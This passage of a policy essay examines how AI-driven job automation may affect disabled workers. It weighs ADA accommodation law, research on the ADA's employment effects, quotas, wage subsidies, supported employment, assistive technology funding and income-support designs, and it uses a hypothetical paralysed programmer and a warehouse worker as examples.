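More claims could also change how the public regards people who already receive benefits. *AI, Disability, and the Coming Demand for Universal Basic Income*, a 2026 blog post, predicts that displaced professionals will envy benefits they once viewed with suspicion, and that this will build support for an income paid to everyone. The post offers no evidence that professionals will react this way. They might sympathize more with recipients after applying themselves, or they might resent people who qualified when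 they did not, especially people whose impairments are hard to see.

Concern about costs has led the government to cut off existing recipients before. After the number of recipients grew in the 1970s, the government stepped up its reviews, and in the early 1980s it told nearly half a million people that they no longer qualified. People with mental impairments were especially likely to lose their benefits. Many recipients won them back on appeal, and in 1984 Congress made it harder to remove people whose condition had not improved. That law would give existing recipients some protection if AI led to another round of reviews, but it would not help new applicants if the government made the eligibility test stricter.

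## Laws and programs that could keep work and income within reach

Disability benefits pay people who already have little or no work. Other policies aim to keep disabled people in jobs or get them hired, and most of these depend on suitable jobs existing. If AI reduces office employment, some measures that would help the warehouse worker will do little for the programmer, and others will help neither.

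### What American employers have to change

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) bans discrimination by private employers with at least 15 workers and requires them to accommodate disabled workers who are "qualified". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulations to Implement the Equal Employment Provisions* (2014), a qualified person has the skills, experience and education that a job requires and can perform its essential functions, with or without a reasonable accommodation.

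Essential functions are a job's fundamental duties. A duty can be essential because the job exists to get it done, or because few other employees could take it over. Evidence that a duty is essential includes the employer's judgment, written job descriptions and the time workers spend on it.

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), a reasonable accommodation is a feasible change that lets someone perform a job's essential functions or compete for the job. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the Act's employment provisions, gives examples in its *Enforcement Guidance on Reasonable Accommodation and Undue Hardship under the ADA* (2002). A cashier whose lupus tires her can ask for a stool. A cleaner whose psychiatric disability makes changes of routine hard can ask to stay on one floor while his colleagues rotate. The employer can refuse a change that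 would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense given its resources.

An employer does not have to remove an essential function or lower a production standard that applies to everyone. If AI doubles what most bookkeepers produce, a firm can double its standard. It may have to provide a version of the software that a blind bookkeeper can use, but it doesn't have to let her keep working to the old standard.

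AI can also widen the Act's protection. J. J. Keller's *Disabilities and ADA*, a compliance guide, gives the example of a job whose written description includes reading gauges and adjusting a machine. If a computer now does both, what workers actually do is better evidence of the job's essential functions than the old description. If scanners read the delivery notes for everyone in a warehouse, the employer would find it hard to argue that reading them is essential. A man who reads poorly could then be qualified for a job that the employer could previously deny him by law.

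### When the employer abolishes the job

The duty to accommodate doesn't require an employer to keep a job in existence. If the programmer's firm replaces her whole department with software, no change of equipment or hours will let her do her old job, because that job no longer exists. The firm can dismiss her along with everyone else, as long as it doesn't select her because of her disability.

Under the Act's right to reassignment, an employee who can no longer do her job because of a disability must get a suitable vacant position if one exists, even if another candidate is better qualified. This right would probably not apply to the programmer, who would lose her job because of automation, not her paralysis.

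Even an employee who has a right to reassignment may get little help from it in a shrinking office. According to the EEOC, the employer does not have to create a position, move someone out of one, or teach the employee a skill the new job requires. A position counts as vacant if it will open in four weeks, but not if it will open in six months.

The right to work from home has similar limits. Under EEOC guidance from February 2026, summarized in Keating Muething & Klekamp's *Back to the Office*, employers may have to allow remote work when an employee needs it to perform essential functions, but not when the work must happen on site or the employee merely prefers it. The agency's 2002 examples of jobs that people might do at home were telemarketer and proofreader, both of which AI can now largely do.

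The pandemic, not the law, made remote work common. Bloom and colleagues point out that disability advocates had asked for accommodations for years with little success, and that the EEOC and the courts had mostly ruled that employers did not have to offer work from home.

### Whether the ADA reduced employment

A law that makes disabled workers more expensive could discourage employers from hiring them. Acemoglu and Angrist (2001), in *Consequences of Employment Protection?*, set out the possible effects in a model. In simplified form, the cost of employing a disabled worker is

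wage + net cost of accommodation + expected cost of a lawsuit over firing − expected cost of a lawsuit over not hiring.

The risk of being sued by a rejected applicant works like a hiring subsidy, because an employer avoids that risk by hiring the applicant. This incentive was probably weak. Of the complaints that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission received directly between July 1992 and September 1997, 62.9% concerned dismissals and similar decisions, and only 9.4% concerned hiring.

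Acemoglu and Angrist used survey data to compare how many weeks disabled and non-disabled people worked before and after the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect in July 1992. Relative to the change among non-disabled people of the same sex and age, disabled men aged 21 to 39 worked 2.9 fewer weeks in 1995 than in 1987, and disabled women worked five fewer in 1994. These are large losses, since disabled men in this age group had worked about 20 weeks a year and disabled women about 18. Disabled men aged 40 to 58 lost fewer weeks, and disabled women of that age showed no clear effect.

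The losses were larger in medium-sized firms than in small ones, which were exempt, or in large ones, which could absorb the costs more easily. They were also larger in states with more complaints. Both patterns suggest that the law was responsible.

Disability benefits are another possible cause. The share of disabled men aged 21 to 39 who received them rose from 33% in 1988 to 42% in 1996. If half of the additional recipients would otherwise have worked, benefits lowered the group's employment rate by

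(42 − 33) × ½ = 4.5 percentage points,

out of a total fall of seven. Acemoglu and Angrist reply that benefit receipt began to rise in 1989, while employment fell sharply only after the Act took effect.

In *The Wage and Employment Effects of the Americans with Disabilities Act*, DeLeire (2000) used a different survey and found that disabled men's employment rate was 7.2 percentage points lower after the Act. But the decline in that survey began in 1990, two years before employers had any new duties. Employers might have reacted early, but Acemoglu and Angrist found no sign of this. The studies agree that employment fell but disagree about when, which weakens the case that the Act caused the whole decline.

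Critics also objected that both studies identified disabled people by whether they reported a health condition that limited their work. As Kruse and Schur (2003) explain in *Employment of People with Disabilities Following the ADA*, a wheelchair user who gets a suitable computer job may stop reporting that his condition limits his work. He would then no longer be counted as disabled, and the employment rate of those still counted would fall. Kruse and Schur tried 14 definitions of disability. Employment fell among people with work limitations but rose among people who had difficulty with specific activities and were able to work.

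In *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Employment of People with Disabilities* (2003), DeLeire replies that leaving out everyone who says they can't work removes many of the people the law may have harmed, since someone may be unable to work because no employer will accommodate them. He suggests that the Act may have helped people who needed few changes and hurt jobseekers who needed expensive ones. The economist Carolyn Weaver had predicted in 1991 that employers would favor people who were cheaper to accommodate.

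More recent research supports this explanation. According to the National Academies' *Workforce and Workplace Trends in Disability and Disability Policy* (2025), Luigi Pistaferri reported that the Americans with Disabilities Act had a negative effect on employment among people whose disabilities affect their work and a positive effect among other disabled people. *Revisiting the Employment Effects of the Americans with Disabilities Act* (Lise, Pastorino and Pistaferri, 2023) separates the two groups because the law covers both.

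Differences between states provide the best evidence on which part of the Americans with Disabilities Act affected employment. Before 1990, some states already required employers to accommodate disabled workers, while many others banned discrimination without requiring accommodation. *Disaggregating Employment Protection* (Jolls and Prescott, 2004) found that employment of disabled people fell by about 10% just after the Act in states where the duty to accommodate was new, compared with states that already had one. A new ban on discrimination had little or no effect. In later years employment was lower in both groups of states, so the Act probably did not cause the continuing decline.

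The duty to accommodate under the Americans with Disabilities Act seems to have reduced employment for a few years, mainly among people whom employers expected to be expensive. The long-run effect may have been better. *The Earnings Consequences of the Americans with Disabilities Act* (Thompkins, 2013) found that the Act eventually raised disabled people's weekly wages. Congress broadened the definition of disability in 2008, so the estimates from the 1990s may not apply to the current law.

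If the cost of accommodation was the main problem, cheap AI tools could make the law work better. DeLeire cites a survey from around 1980 in which most accommodations cost little, but 8% cost more than $2,000 and 2% more than $20,000. Software can replace some expensive help, such as a person who reads documents aloud, but not an elevator, so deaf and blind workers would benefit more than wheelchair users if the tools are good enough.

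### Whether automation can be indirect discrimination

*AI and the Disappearance of Accessible Work* suggests that eliminating desk jobs may be indirect discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010. An employer discriminates indirectly if a rule or practice it applies to everyone puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the employer can't justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. For disability, the disadvantaged group is people with the same disability, not disabled people in general. This helps the argument because losing desk jobs affects people very differently depending on their impairment.

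Suppose a firm has 40 desk workers and 60 site workers, and replaces 30 of the desk workers with software. Its five wheelchair users all work at desks, and four of them (80%) lose their jobs, compared with 26 of the other 95 employees (27%). A tribunal might well accept that the firm's practice put wheelchair users at a particular disadvantage.

The firm would then have to justify its decision. British courts have generally not accepted saving money alone as a justification, but the firm could argue that it needed the software to compete or to serve customers faster. Its case would be weaker if it had ignored a less harmful option, such as offering the ten remaining desk jobs to wheelchair users who were about as qualified as the other candidates.

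The claim is therefore more plausible as a challenge to how a firm chooses whom to keep than as a way to stop automation. It also works only against a particular employer. If thousands of firms each stop recruiting for a few desk jobs, a wheelchair user leaving college may find no jobs to apply for and have no particular employer to sue.

Trade unions could negotiate protections that the law doesn't provide. *AI Inequalities*, Dencik's article for the Welsh trade union body TUC Cymru, argues that existing equality duties should make employers examine algorithmic decisions and adjust them for individuals. These duties would help most with hiring and monitoring software. *The Intersection of Technology, Disability Rights and Worker Rights*, by National Disability Institute and New Disabled South, recommends collective bargaining as well as audits. A union contract could require a firm to offer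 retraining before it automates a department, or to reserve some of the remaining desk jobs for people who can't do the manual ones. Such a contract would protect existing employees better than people looking for a first job.

### Advice for employers

Governments often try to change hiring by informing and training employers. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Supporting employers to recruit disabled people and people with health conditions* (2026) reviewed evaluations from Britain and other rich countries published since 1997. It found only 15 studies of moderate or high quality.

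The most promising practices for reducing bias in hiring included training recruiters, hiding identifying details on applications and asking all candidates the same questions. Some studies also used AI prompts. There is fairly good evidence that such practices reduce bias. But a recruiter may judge a blind candidate more fairly and still prefer someone else, and there is no evidence that the practices lead employers to hire more disabled people.

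The review also found little evidence on whether results differ between booms and recessions. This gap matters because fair treatment helps the warehouse worker less when 30 former clerks apply for the same job. Fair treatment could still help the programmer get one of the remaining desk jobs.

### Quotas

A hiring quota requires firms to employ a minimum number or share of disabled people, and usually charges them for each worker they fall short. The Americans with Disabilities Act doesn't set quotas or require employers to prefer disabled applicants, according to official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations.

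In Austria, firms must employ one disabled worker for every 25 non-disabled workers or pay a tax. In a 2013 study, the economists Rafael Lalive, Jean-Philippe Wuellrich and Josef Zweimüller found that the tax led firms with 25 non-disabled workers to employ about 12% more disabled workers, or about one extra disabled worker for every 25 such firms. Some firms also kept their workforce just below the threshold to avoid the tax. The increase in employment was larger in low-wage firms, so this kind of quota may do more for people seeking warehouse jobs than for programmers.

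Most quotas for employing disabled people don't distinguish between impairments. An employer can therefore meet the quota with the people who are cheapest to employ, and AI can change which people those are. Suppose a distribution company must employ ten disabled people or pay $5,000 a year for each person it falls short. The table gives invented figures for the extra annual cost of employing someone with each impairment.

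| Worker | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Deaf worker | $4,000 | $500 |
| Worker with an intellectual disability | $7,000 | $4,500 |

Suppose a quota law requires a company to employ ten disabled people or pay a charge. Before AI, the company meets the quota by hiring wheelchair users for its office. AI then eliminates most of the office work, and inventing jobs for them would cost more than the charge. Captions and translation software have made deaf workers cheap to employ in the warehouse, so the company fills all ten places with them. Because it meets the quota both times, official figures show no change, although every wheelchair user has lost their job.

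The worker with an intellectual disability gains nothing either, because although hiring him now costs less than paying the charge, the company will do so only if it can't find enough deaf applicants. A quota that treats all impairments alike could therefore speed up the redistribution of disadvantage.

Governments that set disability hiring quotas can give employers extra credit for hiring people they tend to avoid. Germany, for instance, lets some workers who are especially hard to place count as two or three toward the quota. But officials have to decide which workers earn extra credit, and their categories may soon be out of date. A rule written in 2020 might have given extra credit for deaf warehouse workers and none for wheelchair users in offices, which would no longer fit if automation made office jobs scarce.

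### Wage subsidies

A wage subsidy pays an employer part of a disabled worker's wage. It can be larger for people who produce less, which reduces the incentive to hire only the cheapest workers. In 1998, Denmark introduced such a scheme, Flexjob, for people with a lasting reduction in their capacity to work. Nabanita Datta Gupta and Mona Larsen compared eligible people with closely matched ineligible people. They estimated that the scheme raised the employment rate among those aged 35 to 44 by 33 percentage points, from 44%.

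That effect is far larger than the Austrian quota's, though the two studies measure different things. Matching also can't rule out unrecorded differences between eligible people and the comparison group, such as how much they wanted to work.

A subsidy suits the warehouse worker well. If he produces 67% as much as a colleague who earns $16 an hour, a subsidy of

(1 − 0.67) × $16 ≈ $5.30 an hour

makes him as good value to the employer. It would also let him compete with displaced clerks without accepting a lower wage. The government would have to reassess the amount as technology changed, and some of the money would go to employers who would have hired him anyway.

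If software can do the programmer's $90,000 job for $5,000 a year, the government would have to pay her firm a subsidy of about $85,000 a year to keep her. It could instead give her that money directly, and she could spend her time on something more useful than duplicating the software's work. A smaller subsidy makes sense only if she still does something the software can't.

### Supported employment

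Supported employment programs find a person an ordinary job quickly and then help them keep it, instead of training them for years in a separate workshop. A specialist might negotiate with the employer, teach the job on site and return when problems arise.

The best evidence concerns people with severe mental illness. In a trial that Tom Burns and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2007, 312 people in six European cities received either this kind of support or the usual vocational services. Over 18 months, 55% of the first group worked for at least one day, compared with 28% of the second. Because a single day of work was enough to count, the trial does not show that most people in the first group found lasting work.

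The program's success also varied with local unemployment. A job coach can more easily persuade an employer to consider someone when the employer has few other applicants. If displaced office workers crowd into manual jobs, coaches will probably place fewer people for the same money.

AI guidance might let each job coach support more people with intellectual disabilities by handling routine reminders. The coach would still have to find the job and notice when a worker was unhappy or a supervisor was losing patience. The programmer needs this help less, since she already knows how to work and would mainly lack job openings.

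### Publicly funded technology

The Chinese calling system for deaf couriers remains the best-measured example of a new AI tool that raised disabled workers' pay. Jamison reports that deaf couriers were 37% more likely than hearing couriers to get a bad customer rating before the system arrived, and that their incomes rose by 11% afterward. The delivery company provided the system without a public grant because faster deliveries were worth money.

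Public funding matters more for tools with few users. If an eye-control system costs $3 million to develop and a million people use it, each has to pay $3 to cover development. If only 1,000 people use it, each has to pay $3,000, before the cost of the equipment. The government could pay for development, buy the finished system for users or require large software companies to make their products work with it.

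Another gap in American accommodation law is that employers do not have to provide hearing aids, wheelchairs or similar devices that a person also needs off the job. An employer might not have to buy camera glasses for a blind worker who also uses them to cross the street. Schemes such as Britain's Access to Work can fill some of these gaps by paying for equipment and support that employers are not expected to cover. A worker who owns the equipment can also change employers without applying for it again.

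Public money can also strengthen the law by making it harder for employers to justify refusing an accommodation. When officials judge whether an accommodation would cause undue hardship, they consider its cost after tax credits and outside funding. A small firm could reasonably refuse to buy a $15,000 device, but not if a grant covered $14,000 of the cost.

Technology funding is the employment measure most likely to help both workers. It could help the programmer compete for the remaining desk jobs and the warehouse worker qualify for jobs that now require reading, but it would help neither if employers had no openings.

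### Income support

Some people will have no job whatever employers and governments do, so income support has to cover them too. A government can pay people because they are disabled or because they have no work. Suppose the programmer needs $1,200 a month for ordinary living costs and another $1,000 for personal care, equipment and accessible transport. A flat payment of $1,200 would be enough for a laid-off colleague without an impairment but would leave her $1,000 short.

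A disability payment can cover these extra costs, but officials need a test to decide who gets it, and the test will sometimes give the wrong result. It may also measure the wrong thing. The warehouse worker could fail to qualify under the American test even if no employer would hire him. A payment for anyone without work would reach him without a medical assessment.

If recipients of such a payment have to look for work, officials must still decide who is too ill to do so. A basic income paid to everyone would avoid those decisions but would cost much more, because most of it would go to people with jobs.

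A government could also combine the two approaches. Imagine 1,000 people without work, of whom 200 have extra costs of $1,000 a month.

| Monthly support | Cost | Who goes short |
|---|---|---|
| $2,200 for the 200 with extra costs | $440,000 | The other 800 |
| $1,200 for everyone without work | $1.2 million | The 200 with extra costs |
| $2,200 for everyone without work | $2.2 million | Nobody |
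| $1,200 for everyone, plus $1,000 for the 200 | $1.4 million | Nobody |

The last option still needs a test for the additional $1,000, but a mistake does less damage because someone officials wrongly refuse still gets $1,200 instead of nothing. Officials can also base the test on a person's expenses, which are easier to check than whether that person could do some hypothetical job.

The payment for extra costs should continue when someone finds work, because the programmer needs help getting out of bed whether or not she has a job. If she lost the payment when she returned to work, a part-time job paying $900 a month would leave her worse off. In Britain, people can already receive the Personal Independence Payment in or out of work.

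### What society owes to each group

The programmer would lose her career, while many people with intellectual disabilities have never had a job. When public money is limited, a government has to decide whether her loss gives her a stronger claim to it than they have.

One argument for compensating a programmer who can't use her hands and has lost income to automation is that she relied on the existing economy. She spent years learning to program because schools and employers told her it was a good career for someone with her impairment. She may have a mortgage she could afford only on her old salary. Another argument is that most people gain from cheaper software while she bears an unusually large share of the losses, so it seems fair for those who gain to compensate her.

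But compensation for losses favors people who used to be better off. If the programmer's income falls from $90,000 to $20,000, she has a large loss to claim for. A man who has lived on $12,000 since he left school has lost nothing, although he is still poorer. A program that replaced most of her salary and ignored him would preserve the old economy's inequalities after the reasons for them had gone. On Arneson's priority view, the man would usually have the stronger claim to each additional dollar, because his life as a whole has gone worse.

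The programmer's reliance on her former salary seems to justify temporary help. For a year or two, payments linked to it could let her sell her house, retrain or look for one of the remaining desk jobs without a sudden collapse in her living standards. After that, it is hard to see why she should receive more than someone with the same needs who never had a career, though her care costs may still entitle her to a larger payment than his.

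AI also strengthens the claim of people who have always been out of work, because it makes including them cheaper. Employers and governments have often refused to include them because of the cost. If a $300 headset can do part of what once took a full-time job coach, that justification becomes weaker, and a refusal that was reasonable in 2015 may be unjust now. Their claim differs from the programmer's, which arises because AI has taken away something she had.
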